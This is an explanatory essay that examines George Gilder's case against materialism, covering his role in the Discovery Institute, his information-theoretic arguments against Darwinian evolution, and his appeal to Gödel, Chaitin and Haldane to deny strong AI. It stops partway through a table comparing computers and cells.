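# George Gilder's case against materialism, from intelligent design to artificial intelligence

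## Gilder, the Discovery Institute and the ideas in dispute

George Gilder, an American writer on economics and technology, argues that information cannot come from matter alone, because a mind must compose a message and the physical medium that carries it does not determine its content. He therefore rejects both the Darwinian account of life and the idea that a computer could be a mind. Both arguments are directed against materialism, the view that everything that exists, including minds, is physical or wholly depends on the physical. Materialists can accept that a chemist could not learn a novel's plot by analyzing its ink. They hold only that plots and readers cannot exist without something physical to sustain them.

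Gilder is a writer who trained as neither a biologist nor a computer scientist. He graduated from Harvard and wrote speeches for Nelson Rockefeller, George Romney and Richard Nixon, according to a speaker biography from VDE, the German electrical engineers' association. He then wrote books against feminism and the welfare state, followed by *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a bestselling case for supply-side economics, the doctrine that production rather than consumer spending drives growth. In the 1980s he turned to computers. According to WBUR's *The Gilder Boom* (2003), The Wall Street Journal once said his "slightest utterance" could move markets, but he also helped inflate the telecommunications bubble and lost his fortune when it burst. Even Gerard, in *Creationism on the Blockchain*, a scathing review of a later Gilder book, rates his grasp of technology well above that of most popular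 science writers. Gerard cites his early-1990s forecast that the most common personal computer would be a digital phone able to recognize speech and navigate streets. That record is a reason to take Gilder seriously on chips and networks, but it lends little weight to his claims about genes or consciousness.

### From *Microcosm* to the Discovery Institute

In *Evolution and Me*, an essay for the conservative magazine National Review, Gilder (2006) traced his doubts about Darwin back some forty years, to his work on the antifeminist book *Sexual Suicide*, when books on the animal nature of human beings were popular. A memory recorded so much later is weak evidence for the order of events, and a book from 1989 is better evidence.

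*Microcosm* is mostly a history of the semiconductor industry and a plea for free enterprise, but Gilder (1989) set both within a philosophical argument. He already wrote there of "the materialist superstition", meaning the belief in "a world of solid phenomena, mechanically interconnected in chains of cause and effect". He used quantum physics to argue against this belief. The atoms of a solid object are mostly empty space, an electron has no definite position, and in a famous experiment a single electron passes through two holes in a screen at once. These points count against a picture of the world as tiny billiard balls, but not against materialism as philosophers now define it, because an electron without a definite position is still a physical thing, and physicists describe its behavior with great precision.

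Gilder's best-known line from the book, which Crisis Magazine quotes, has a different, largely economic sense: "The central event of the twentieth century is the overthrow of matter." Chips consist of silicon, oxygen and aluminum, which are among the most common elements in the Earth's crust, so nearly all of a chip's value lies in its design. That is a fair observation about chips, but it has no bearing on whether the designer's mind is physical. Gilder nevertheless moved freely between the economics of chips and the nature of mind, and in a passage that The Christian Science Monitor's *Excerpt From 'Microcosm'* reprinted, he declared matter "subordinate to mind and spirit".

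The book also contained an early version of his doubts about thinking machines. Most computers of the time had a von Neumann architecture, in which a central processor handles instructions one after another. According to Kirkus Reviews (1989), Gilder argued that designers committed to this architecture had fallen for the materialist fallacy that they could build a better logical machine than the human brain. He admired other engineers who were turning to parallel and analog chips that imitated the brain. His objection was therefore at least partly about engineering, and it was narrower than his later one. Around 2008, aged 68, he told Ruthie Blum Leibowitz of The Jerusalem Post that a computer would never be conscious, however many transistors it had.

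Gilder founded the Discovery Institute in Seattle in 1990, after *Microcosm* appeared, with Bruce Chapman, his college roommate and a former Reagan administration official. It began as a branch of the Hudson Institute, an older conservative think tank, and became independent the following year. Its first subjects were transportation, regional policy, economics and the environment. Seattle Weekly's *Discovery’s Creation* dates its turn to intelligent design to 1994, when a young philosopher named Stephen Meyer introduced Chapman to the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. By 1995 Gilder and Chapman were negotiating with the Ahmansons, a wealthy California family, who pledged $250,000 a year for three years. In August 1996 the Institute announced nearly a million dollars from two foundations for a Center for the Renewal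 of Science and Culture, as Eugenie Scott reported in the National Center for Science Education's *Anti-evolutionists Form, Fund Think Tank* (1997).

These dates show that Gilder did not learn his opposition to materialism from the Institute. He had published the phrase, the ranking of mind over matter and a first attack on mechanical brains before the Institute existed, and he then helped to raise the money for its work on evolution. The Institute could have supplied the biology. Gilder's own explanation fits this sequence. He told Blum Leibowitz that he came to intelligent design after seeing the same "top-down" structure in economics, computing and network theory.

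The Institute's wider ambitions became public through a leak. In January 1999 Matt Duss, a part-time worker in a Seattle copy room, was given a document stamped "TOP SECRET" to photocopy, and he kept a copy. His friend Tim Rhodes posted it online on February 5. The anonymous "Wedge" document stated that the new Center sought "nothing less than the overthrow of materialism and its cultural legacies". It compared materialist science to a giant tree, and the Center's strategy to a small wedge that could split the trunk at its weakest points. The Center would start with research fellowships, then seek publicity, and then openly confront materialist scientists and possibly provide legal help for the cause in schools. It hoped design theory would be the dominant perspective in science within twenty years. The wording resembles that of *Microcosm*, but this doesn't prove that Gilder contributed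 to the document.

Some five years later the Discovery Institute published a defiant reply, *The “Wedge Document”*. Its staff called the plan an early fundraising proposal, stood by the contents and denied any wish for theocracy. They also distinguished a theory's religious implications from the evidence for it: "Motives don't matter in science. Evidence does." This is a correct rule for judging arguments, including Gilder's. But the staff also blamed materialism for eugenics and genocide in the same reply, and if motives are irrelevant to whether a theory is true, so are its alleged moral effects. In Darwinian Conservatism's *George Gilder's Intelligent Design Creationism* (2006), Larry Arnhart, a conservative who accepts Darwin, described Gilder as calling Darwinian materialism both morally corrupting and scientifically false in a 2006 essay, though only the second charge bears on whether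 Gilder is right.

Artificial intelligence was an early target of the Institute. The reply lists strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and not merely perform tasks well, among the theories that the Center's fellows had set out to challenge. It singles out the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for describing people as "computers made of meat". Discovery Institute staff treated strong AI as one more materialist theory of mind. Many people do accept both strong AI and materialism, but neither entails the other. A materialist can reject strong AI on the grounds that consciousness depends on the chemistry of living neurons, which no program supplies. Someone who believes in nonphysical minds can think that such a mind might attach to a machine as readily as to a brain. Even a successful argument against materialism would therefore need a further step to show that computers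 cannot have minds.

In 2002 the Institute published *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a debate over the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of conscious computers. It later set up the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which runs the website Mind Matters. Gilder spoke on the panel at the Center's Dallas launch in 2019, a recording of which accompanies Mind Matters' *George Gilder*. The Center's stated purpose is to explain the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", so its staff take human uniqueness as a premise. The Institute's imprint published Gilder's *Gaming AI* in 2020. Because *Microcosm* had appeared 31 years earlier, the Center could not have supplied the starting point of his argument, though it could give him collaborators and an audience.

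### Intelligent design and its standing

Advocates of intelligent design mostly accept that the Earth is ancient, unlike the creationists who date it by the Bible. Many also accept that natural selection, the spread of inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, causes some change. They deny that it can produce new basic kinds of organism. The biochemist Michael Behe bases his argument on "irreducibly complex" structures in the cell, which stop working if any one part is missing. Meyer bases his on the information encoded in DNA, and his version is closest to Gilder's.

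Scientists overwhelmingly reject the claim. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and most other scientific organizations deny that evolution is a theory in crisis. Scott wrote for the National Center for Science Education that intelligent design had influenced neither evolutionary biology nor any other mainstream science. She also distinguished materialism as a philosophy from materialism as a working rule, under which scientists look only for natural explanations because supernatural ones lead nowhere. The Institute objects that such a rule excludes design before anyone has looked at the evidence. That objection has some force against the rule, but it does not address Scott's point that intelligent design had not influenced mainstream science.

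The question reached a federal court through a case in Dover, Pennsylvania. *Devolution* (Orr, 2005), published in The New Yorker, reports that in October 2004 the town's school board ordered that biology students be told about "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and about intelligent design as an alternative. The Institute warned that the policy went too far, but when a group of parents sued, two Institute fellows, Behe and the microbiologist Scott Minnich, testified for the board. Seattle Weekly reported that Behe conceded under cross-examination that no peer-reviewed journal had published research supporting intelligent design's claims.

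Judge John E. Jones (2005), in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, struck the policy down on December 20, 2005. He held that intelligent design is not science and cannot separate itself from its "creationist, and thus religious, antecedents" (quoted in Education Week, 2005). Nobody appealed, so the ruling binds only the Middle District of Pennsylvania. Institute officials called Jones an activist judge, but in The Seattle Times' *Seattle's Discovery Institute scrambling to rebound after intelligent-design ruling* (2006), Chapman admitted that Dover was "a disaster in a sense, as a public-relations matter". The ruling matters less to Gilder's case than the testimony does, because Jones could decide what a public school may teach under the First Amendment, where religious purpose counts, without deciding whether information requires a mind.

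In a Boston Globe profile of July 2005, "The evolution of George Gilder", published five months before the ruling, Gilder said, "Intelligent design itself does not have any content." Critics still quote the remark, and The Panda's Thumb's *Gilder*, a post on a blog that defends evolution, presented it as a confession. The remark seems milder in the fuller exchange, which The Panda's Thumb's *More on Gilder, and Kansas* (2005) reproduces. Gilder was answering a question about the Institute's agenda for schools. He said that neither he nor the Institute was pushing to have intelligent design taught as an alternative to Darwin; they wanted schools to teach criticisms of Darwinism. Rob Crowther of the Institute then asked him to clarify. Gilder replied that intelligent design "does not answer the question of the source of the design", and that the term draws attention away from the flaws in the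 Darwinian account and towards a designer about whom science probably cannot know anything.

The explanation is believable, and it rules out the crudest reading, that Gilder had called his own position empty. But Gilder still concedes a good deal. Within weeks, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2005) concluded in *Show Me the Science* that if intelligent design has no content, there is no controversy to teach. The concession also means that intelligent design adds no independent evidence to Gilder's wider case. If science can find out nothing about the designer, that case depends entirely on the negative argument that matter and natural selection could not have produced the information in living things.

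### What Shannon information measures

Gilder told Blum Leibowitz that information theory is "really the basis" of most of his analyses. The engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon founded the subject in 1948. Shannon information is a measure, in bits, of how much uncertainty a message removes. The starting point is the surprisal of a single outcome with probability *p*:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

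An outcome that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Entropy, written *H*, is the average surprisal over all the outcomes a source can produce, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin lands heads or tails with probability ½ each, so either result carries −log₂ ½ = 1 bit, and the average is 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, heads carries only −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits. Tails carries −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.64 bits, but comes up on average only once in a hundred tosses. The entropy is the average over both results, (0.99 × 0.0145) + (0.01 × 6.64), or about 0.08 bits per toss. Recording a thousand tosses of the fair coin takes about 1,000 bits, while an efficient code could record a thousand tosses of the biased coin in roughly 81.

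The calculation does not depend on meaning. A tail from the biased coin carries 6.6 bits whether or not two engineers have agreed that tails will stand for "the dam has burst".

Gilder's favorite rule from information theory is that a high-entropy message needs a low-entropy carrier, meaning the physical medium that bears the message, such as paper, a radio wave, a chip or a DNA molecule. This is a sensible rule of thumb for engineers, since a radio receiver can pick out the sender's changes to a wave because the wave is otherwise regular. But Shannon's formulas require only a source with several possible outcomes and a probability for each. A fair coin meets that requirement without a mind, and it has the highest entropy a two-sided coin can have. If information needs a mind, the reason has to come from outside Shannon's mathematics.

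## The information argument against Darwinian evolution

Gilder's fullest case against Darwin is *Evolution and Me*, which National Review dated July 17, 2006, seven months after the Dover ruling. The essay wanders through economics, quantum physics and the opening of St. John's Gospel, and Gilder never sets the argument out in order. Put in order, its premises are these:

1. Information is independent of its carrier.
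2. Whatever physical causes determine is predictable, and so it is not information.
3. Under the Central Dogma, Francis Crick's principle that sequence information passes from nucleic acids to proteins and not back, the message in DNA comes before the protein.
4. "Wherever there is information, there is a preceding intelligence."

Gilder concludes that the information in living things came from an intelligence, not from chemistry or natural selection. Premise 4 alone would yield that conclusion, since everyone agrees that DNA carries information in some sense. Gilder needs the other premises to support premise 4. They are supposed to rule out matter as a source of information, which leaves mind.

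Gilder also briefly charges that Darwin's theory is a tautology: "What survives is fit; what is fit survives." But the theory claims that some heritable traits improve an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing, and that could have turned out false. In *The Techno-Geek Speaks Greek*, on The Panda's Thumb, a biologist answered Gilder's essay with Peter and Rosemary Grant's work on Darwin's finches, which found that a difference of half a millimeter in beak size measurably changed a bird's chance of survival. Researchers can measure a beak without knowing whether the bird will survive, so the finding is not true by definition.

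### Carriers and messages

Gilder compares DNA to a sheet of paper. DNA's four bases, A, C, G and T, are attached to a backbone of sugar and phosphate, which can hold them in any order. Gilder says that the backbone no more dictates the genetic words than a Scrabble rack dictates the words placed on it. He is right about this, but he goes further and writes that DNA's "chemistry is irrelevant to its content".

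The Panda's Thumb objected that much of what nucleic acids do depends on their chemistry. A strand of RNA, DNA's close chemical relative, can fold back and pair with itself, forming a stem with a loop at the end. Cells need these stem-loops to bind proteins and to regulate how they read their genes. The order of the bases determines the shape, but the shape works only because the strand is made of RNA, so the same letters printed on paper could not regulate a gene.

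The stem-loops refute Gilder's general statement but not his narrower one about the backbone. Darwinian evolution, however, requires the narrower statement to be true. If chemistry permitted only one order of bases, mutation could produce no variants, and natural selection would have nothing to act on. Something other than the backbone must explain the order of bases in a gene, and a long history of mutation and selection is a candidate.

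### Determined and predictable

The premise about determination is the most technical of the four. Gilder writes, "If it is determined, it is predictable and thus by definition not information." His reasoning is that Shannon equated information with surprise, and an outcome fixed by physical law is not surprising.

This runs together two different things, whether something causes an outcome and whether a receiver can foresee it. Shannon's measure of what gets through a channel keeps them apart. Let *X* be the signal that goes in and *Y* the signal that comes out. The mutual information between them is

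*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the receiver's uncertainty about the output beforehand, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty about the output that would remain for someone who already knew the input. The remaining uncertainty is noise. Suppose the sender transmits the results of fair coin tosses, so that *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit per toss:

| Chance that the channel flips a symbol | *H*(*Y*\|*X*) | Information transmitted |
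|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 11% | about 0.5 bits | about 0.5 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the perfect channel the input completely determines the output, and that channel transmits the most information. By Gilder's definition it would transmit none.

Gilder could reply that only the input has to be free of physical causes. But even if Newton's laws determine how a die lands, the result still gives information to a gambler who cannot do the calculation.

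### What the Central Dogma rules out

To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and reads the copy three bases at a time. There are 4³ = 64 possible triplets, called codons, and only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. Crick claimed that sequence information that has passed into a protein cannot pass back out. Cells have no machinery that reads a chain of amino acids and writes the corresponding DNA. The principle does allow RNA to be copied back into DNA, as happens with viruses such as HIV.

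Gilder treats this one-way flow as a mathematical necessity. He quotes Hubert Yockey, a physicist who applied information theory to biology, as saying that a 20-letter alphabet cannot transfer information to a 64-letter one. This claim is mistaken. A table that assigns each amino acid one of its codons can convert any protein sequence into DNA, and biologists routinely use such tables when they order synthetic genes. But nobody can recover from the protein which of the equivalent codons the original gene used. The one-way flow is therefore a fact about cells. It could not follow from Shannon's theory, because mutual information is the same in both directions, with *I*(*X*;*Y*) always equal to *I*(*Y*;*X*).

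The dogma does count against Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's belief that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In molecular terms, changes in the body's proteins would have to be transferred to the DNA of its eggs or sperm, and Crick's principle rules out the most direct way this could happen.

Natural selection does not need proteins to rewrite DNA. A copying error alters the DNA in an egg or sperm cell, and the offspring's cells build a slightly different protein. If the new protein helps, that offspring has more young, many of which inherit the altered DNA. The protein affects only how many copies of the gene reach the next generation.

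Gilder nevertheless groups Darwin with Lamarck, Stalin and Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics. The Panda's Thumb pointed out that Lysenko's doctrine was thoroughly anti-Darwinian. Gilder's case is stronger against Darwin himself, who thought that parents' traits blend and who borrowed from Lamarck because he could not explain heredity. Biologists replaced Darwin's ideas about heredity with Gregor Mendel's genetics in the early twentieth century, and the resulting theory fits the Central Dogma better than Darwin's own version did.

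Gilder also attacks the biologist Barry Commoner for arguing that proteins must have preceded DNA because cells cannot make DNA without protein enzymes. Gilder replies that cells cannot make those enzymes without DNA or RNA. Both claims are true of modern cells, so modern cells cannot show which molecule came first in history. Under the RNA World hypothesis, which The Panda's Thumb accused Gilder of overlooking, RNA preceded both DNA and proteins, since it can store a sequence and also speed up reactions.

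How the first self-copying molecules formed is a harder question, and natural selection cannot fully answer it, because selection needs something that already copies itself. *Darwinism at AEI* (2007), in The American Spectator, reports that Gilder insisted at a May 2007 debate that "the information precedes the proteins", and adds that we know nothing about how the information first got into DNA. "Nothing" is too strong, but this is Gilder's most defensible ground in biology. Still, not knowing how the first replicators formed is not evidence that a mind made them.

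### Whether information needs a mind

Gilder also claims that intelligence precedes all information. He calls this "the central dogma of intelligent design" and supports it mainly by generalizing from software, which people write. The claim is false for information in Shannon's sense, as the fair coin example showed. Gilder might mean only messages that someone intends, but he would then have to show that DNA is such a message, which is the point in dispute.

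Natural selection is a counterexample, because it can add information to DNA. Suppose the four bases are equally common at one position in a population's DNA. The entropy at that position is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If organisms with G there survive better, and after many generations the whole population has G, the entropy has fallen to zero and the position has gained 2 bits of information.

The fall in entropy alone does not show that the site has gained information *about* anything, since in a small population a base can take over by luck. The difference is clear if many populations are spread equally over four environments, each of which favors a different base. Here *E* is the environment and *B* is the base that takes over. If selection fixed the bases, anyone who knows the environment knows the base, and *I*(*B*;*E*) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If luck fixed them, knowing the environment doesn't help,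 and *I*(*B*;*E*) = 2 − 2 = 0. Selection puts 2 bits into the DNA about what works in that environment because the environment determines which base takes over.

Larry Arnhart made the general point against Gilder in Darwinian Conservatism on July 6, before the date on the magazine's cover. Gilder had written that information "does not bubble up from a random flux", and Arnhart replied that this ignores selection. He cited research by Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Travis Collier, in which random mutation creates variation and selection favors the variants suited to the environment, so information about the environment passes into the genome.

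The two-bit figure measures quantity and leaves out what a gene is for. Philosophers of biology broadly agree that talk of genetic information involves more than Shannon's theory. But selection is also relevant to function, since a gene has its present sequence partly because of what earlier copies did for the organisms that carried them.

### The ev simulation and the question of targets

In *Evolution of Biological Information*, the molecular biologist Thomas Schneider (2000) described watching this happen in a computer program called ev. The program models binding sites, the short stretches of DNA that a protein must recognize to switch genes on or off.

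Schneider began with 64 digital organisms, each with a genome of 256 random bases. The program randomly chose 16 fixed positions where a protein should bind. Part of each genome encoded the organism's protein as a threshold and a table of weights that scored any stretch of six bases. The protein bound wherever a stretch scored above the threshold. An organism made a mistake whenever its protein missed one of the 16 sites or bound somewhere else. In every generation, each organism received one random mutation, and the half with the fewest mistakes replaced the other half.

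Picking out 16 sites among 256 positions takes log₂(256/16) = 4 bits per site. Schneider compared this figure with the information present in the sites, measured by how far their bases departed from a random mix. That information started close to zero and could have reached 12 bits per site. After 704 generations one organism made no mistakes, and the information then hovered around 4 bits per site. Schneider also reran the program from generation 1,000 without selection. Mutation continued, but the information halved about every 61 generations. Selection had therefore both built up the information and maintained it.

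Gilder objects to such programs in general. He writes that the scientist's fingerprints are all over them, in the "fitness functions" and "target sequences", so that they demonstrate the need for intelligence that they were supposed to refute. He adds that the computer itself is designed. That last point proves little, since meteorologists write programs that simulate storms, and this doesn't show that storms are designed. The complaint about target sequences fits a famous demonstration by Richard Dawkins, whose program turned random letters into a line from *Hamlet* that Dawkins had typed in. It fits Schneider's program, ev, less well. Ev had target locations, but the bases at those locations and the weights in the protein evolved together without anyone specifying them.

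The locations do affect the scoring, however, and two design advocates, the mathematician William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks, turned this into a technical objection. They define active information as

*I*₊ = log₂(*q*/*p*)

where *p* is the chance that a blind search succeeds and *q* is the chance that an assisted one does. If help raises the odds from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, it has supplied 9 bits. With two co-authors they then took ev apart. Montañez, Ewert and colleagues (2010), in *A Vivisection of the ev Computer Organism*, listed five sources of active information. One is the count of mistakes, which works like the children's game of "warmer" and "colder". Another is the structure of the simulated protein, which tends to produce either very few binding sites or very many. When they let a coin toss decide whether each position in half the genome was a site, ev's success rate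 dropped from 91% to 5%.

These are real findings about how much ev depends on its setup. The paper's further conclusion, that the evolutionary algorithm was not responsible for the success, is much weaker. The paper compares the algorithm with a simpler method, "stochastic hill climbing", which succeeded in all 10,000 runs and needed 10,601 trials on average, against 63,568 for ev's successful runs. But stochastic hill climbing is itself mutation and selection in a single line of descent. It changes one base at random and keeps the change unless it increases the number of mistakes. A footnote in the paper gives the method's usual label, "(1+1)-ES", in which ES stands for evolution strategy.

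The critique of ev draws on a broader principle that its proponents call the conservation of information. In a passage quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), they say that Darwinian processes "at best shuffle around existing information". On this view, evolution may well happen, but it needs a source of information that ordinary evolutionary mechanisms cannot supply. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) contains a formal result of this kind. It shows that the proportion of possible search strategies that yield at least *b* bits of active information is at most 2⁻ᵇ, so fewer than one in a thousand can yield 10 bits or more.

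The mathematics is sound, but the argument goes wrong in applying it to nature. The result counts every possible strategy equally, and the conclusion that good matches are rare assumes no knowledge of the problem. Organisms do not face an arbitrary problem drawn from all conceivable ones. Because of ordinary chemistry, a protein with one changed amino acid often behaves much like the original, so small mutations often have small effects, and selection can build on slight improvements. Why the laws of nature are so favorable is a question about physics, and natural selection can work whatever the answer.

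It also matters little that the information already existed somewhere. Ev's fitness function represents an environment where organisms that cannot control their genes die. Schneider replied to the 2010 paper that evolution captures information about the environment in the genome, and Marks agreed in 2011 that the genome gains information in this way. Both sides therefore accept that selection can put information into DNA, but they still disagree about whether the environment needs a designer. Neither ev nor Crick's principle can support Gilder's position on that question.

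Gilder cannot simply borrow Dembski's earlier "law of conservation of information," because it rests on a different measure of information. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) points out that Dembski's measure rises with order, whereas standard algorithmic information, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, falls. A thousand heads in a row would score high on Dembski's measure, but Gilder identifies information with unexpected bits, so by his definition such a predictable run should contain almost none.

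Ev has scientific weaknesses. Its protein either binds or does not, whereas real ones bind with varying strength, and *A reexamination of information theory-based methods for DNA-binding site identification* reports results that contradict the exact match Schneider predicted between the two measures. But the basic finding does not depend on all-or-nothing binding. In *Adaptive evolution of transcription factor binding sites*, Berg, Willmann and Lässig (2004) derived their fitness function from the biophysics of how proteins bind to DNA and still found that point mutations could rapidly generate a new site.

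Other programs have no fitness function. In Nautilus' *In the beginning there was computation*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes how digital life emerged in one that uses a minimal programming language called bff. Random strings of code meet, run and overwrite parts of each other, and programs that copy themselves eventually appear. People wrote the simulation's rules, but they set no target and did not reward copying.

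### The quarrel among conservatives

Some of the sharpest replies came from Gilder's own political side. John Derbyshire, a National Review contributor, answered the essay on the magazine's website, and by July 13 Reason's *The "Culture War" At National Review* (2006) was recommending the "take-down". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Derbyshire Debunks Gilder*, a post on a law professors' blog, said Derbyshire clearly had the stronger argument. It also asked why conservatives accept the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that markets become orderly without a central planner, yet insist on a designer for living things. The question is awkward for a champion of free markets, but not decisive. Hayek's example shows that order can arise without a planner, but since buyers and sellers have minds, it doesn't show that order can arise without any minds.

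Gilder met both Derbyshire and Arnhart at the May 2007 debate held in Washington by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Arnhart had written that many Darwinians agree with Gilder that life has an emergent order that physics and chemistry alone cannot explain. The Panda's Thumb's *Darwinism and conservatism* (2007) reports that Gilder called talk of emergence "a new popular way of saying 'I have no clue'". That criticism is fair when the word is used in place of an explanation, but it does not apply to Arnhart's argument about selection, which describes a mechanism and does not depend on the word.

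Derbyshire wanted to know whether Darwinism was true, regardless of its effect on conservatism. "The truth value always comes first," he said, according to Andrew Ferguson's *But Is It Good for the Conservatives?* (Washington Examiner, 2007). Gilder replied, "Darwinism may be true, but it's ultimately trivial," and denied that it was a fundamental explanation of creation or the universe. The American Spectator instead took "trivial" to mean that the theory can be made to fit anything, which repeats the charge that it is a tautology.

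On Ferguson's reading, the reply weakens the essay's claim that information always has an intelligence behind it, because if Darwinism may be true, natural selection may have produced much of the information in DNA. Gilder defended the remaining claim, that Darwinism is incomplete, with an example from computing. He said that you can know the position of every atom in a microchip and how each of its gates is flipping, and still have no idea what the computer is doing.

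## From mind above matter to the denial of strong AI

Gilder's microchip example illustrates a hierarchy in which mind ranks above information and information above matter. In *Evolution and Me*, Gilder described a "nested hierarchy" whose higher levels use and constrain the levels below but do not reduce to them. He cited the chemist Michael Polanyi, and also network engineers, who divide a communications system into seven layers, with physical equipment at the bottom and programs and content at the top. On this view, matter cannot produce the genetic message because it ranks below information. Information in turn ranks below mind, so "words in themselves cannot generate mind or intelligence". Gilder counts software among the words, so the essay's argument about biology already rules out strong AI.

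Materialists can accept some of this. An engineer who wants to know why a web page loads slowly will usually look at the software, not the silicon atoms. But higher-level explanations can be useful even if the bottom level settles everything above it, a relation philosophers call supervenience. The design theorist William Dembski defined it fairly in First Things' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999), writing that once all the facts about the nervous system are in place, so are all the facts about intelligent agency. He rightly objected that this does not explain how neurons produce thought. Still, the engineers' seven layers fit the definition, since nobody can alter a web page without altering something physical in a computer. Gilder needs the stronger claim that higher levels could not have come from lower ones, and he turns to Kurt Gödel, Gregory Chaitin and J. B. S. Haldane for support.

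### Gödel's theorem

Gilder writes that the hierarchy "can be proven" and that Gödel, an Austrian logician, did so in 1931 by demonstrating that every logical system depends on premises it cannot prove. What Gödel proved is narrower. His first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It applies to a system that meets three conditions:

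- The system is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A computer program could list its axioms.
- It can prove a certain amount of arithmetic, including basic facts about addition and multiplication.

Any such system has at least one statement in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel gave each formula and each proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

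The theorem does not apply to every formal system. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, meaning that every statement in its language can be proved or disproved. Alfred Tarski later proved the same of elementary geometry. Gilder also confuses axioms with undecidable statements. Mathematicians had known since Euclid that proofs must start from axioms. Gödel discovered that any axioms they choose will leave some questions about whole numbers undecided.

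Adding G as a new axiom produces a stronger system, which has its own undecidable sentence, and so on without end. This forms a hierarchy of a kind, but every level is a formal system that a computer could run, with no mind at the top.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1959, and the physicist Roger Penrose at length in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), made a more direct argument from Gödel's theorem to minds, which Gilder's essay does not use. They argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true when the machine cannot prove it, so the mathematician is not that machine. But the mathematician sees only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. It is hard to see how anyone could know this about a program complicated enough to match a human mathematician,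 so the theorem leaves open whether a mind is a machine.

### Chaitin and the length of a genome

The mathematician Chaitin helped found algorithmic information theory, which assigns each string of symbols *x* a number *K*(*x*), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. For a record of a million fair coin tosses, that program is almost certainly about as long as the record itself. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than 10 bits shorter than an *n*-bit string, and there are 2ⁿ such strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short.

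Gilder credits Chaitin with showing that the laws of physics and chemistry contain "hugely less information than biological phenomena", and concludes that biology stands above them. The comparison of lengths is plausible. Physicists can write their basic equations on a page or two, while the human genome has some three billion bases, at up to 2 bits each. But the laws never had to specify the genome alone:

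*K*(genome) ≤ *K*(laws) + *K*(history) + *c*

Here "history" covers the starting conditions and every chance event since, and *c* is the comparatively short program that applies the laws to that history and outputs the genome. If the genome is long and the laws are short, history must have supplied the difference. Darwinians agree, since they think a genome records a long series of mutations and the environments that selected among them. A long record of coin tosses also contains far more information than the laws of motion, but no one concludes from this that coins rank above physics.

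Six years after Gilder's essay, Chaitin published *Proving Darwin* (2012), a mathematical defense of Darwin. In its model, an organism is a computer program that prints a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. Mutations are random programs that rewrite the organism, and a mutation survives if the new number is bigger. Chaitin compared three ways of reaching the largest number that any program of up to *N* bits can print. Blind search takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps, random mutation with selection takes between *N*² and *N*³, and a perfect designer takes about *N*. For *N* = 100, ignoring constants, that is about 10³⁰ steps for blind search, between ten thousand and a million for selection, and a hundred for the designer.

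The model is too idealized to reveal much about real organisms. It relies on an "oracle" that detects programs that would run forever, which no actual computer could do in every case. But the model's result is strange coming from someone whose theory supposedly puts life beyond Darwinian explanation.

### Haldane's argument and its retraction

Haldane was a British biologist and one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory. Gilder quotes him from 1927: if the motions of atoms in my brain wholly determine my thinking, "I have no reason to suppose my beliefs are true". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

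1. If materialism is true, the motions of atoms wholly determine what people believe.
2. If the motions of atoms wholly determine a belief, nobody has reason to suppose that it is true.
3. Therefore, if materialism is true, nobody has reason to suppose that it is.

Even if sound, an argument of this form would show only that nobody could reasonably believe materialism, not that materialism is false. The second premise also looks wrong. Physical laws determine every step inside a pocket calculator, yet its answers are reliable because engineers arranged the circuits so that the physical steps correspond to the mathematical ones.

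In a 1954 article called "I Repent an Error", Haldane withdrew the argument because a computer obeys the laws of physics and the rules of logic at once. Gilder quotes the 1927 passage without mentioning the retraction, in an essay in which he calls the computer "an insuperable obstacle to Darwinian materialism".

A defender can answer that engineers designed the calculator to give the right answers, while natural selection has no goal. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has built the strongest modern version of Haldane's argument on this point. Selection acts on behavior, and if materialism is true, a belief causes behavior through its neural properties, so what the belief is *about* seems to make no difference. Plantinga imagines a man who wants to pet a tiger and believes that the best way to do so is to run away from it. The man survives even though his belief is false. If each belief has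 an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that at least three-quarters of a thousand beliefs are true is below 10⁻⁵⁸. Anyone who accepts both materialism and evolution would then have reason to distrust all their beliefs, including those two.

The number depends entirely on the assumptions of even odds and independence, and neither is plausible. A neural state counts as a belief about tigers largely because tigers tend to cause it and because it guides how the animal deals with them. On that account, selection for useful neural states is also, roughly, selection for accurate ones. Plantinga's argument is stronger for abstract beliefs, such as materialism, because mistakes about them have rarely been fatal. But it doesn't help the case against strong AI, because Plantinga doubts the reliability of minds that arose without guidance, and a computer has designers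 who can check its answers.

### From the DNA molecule to the chip

Gilder's link between biology and AI is therefore mainly an analogy:

| | Computer | Living cell |
|---|---|---|
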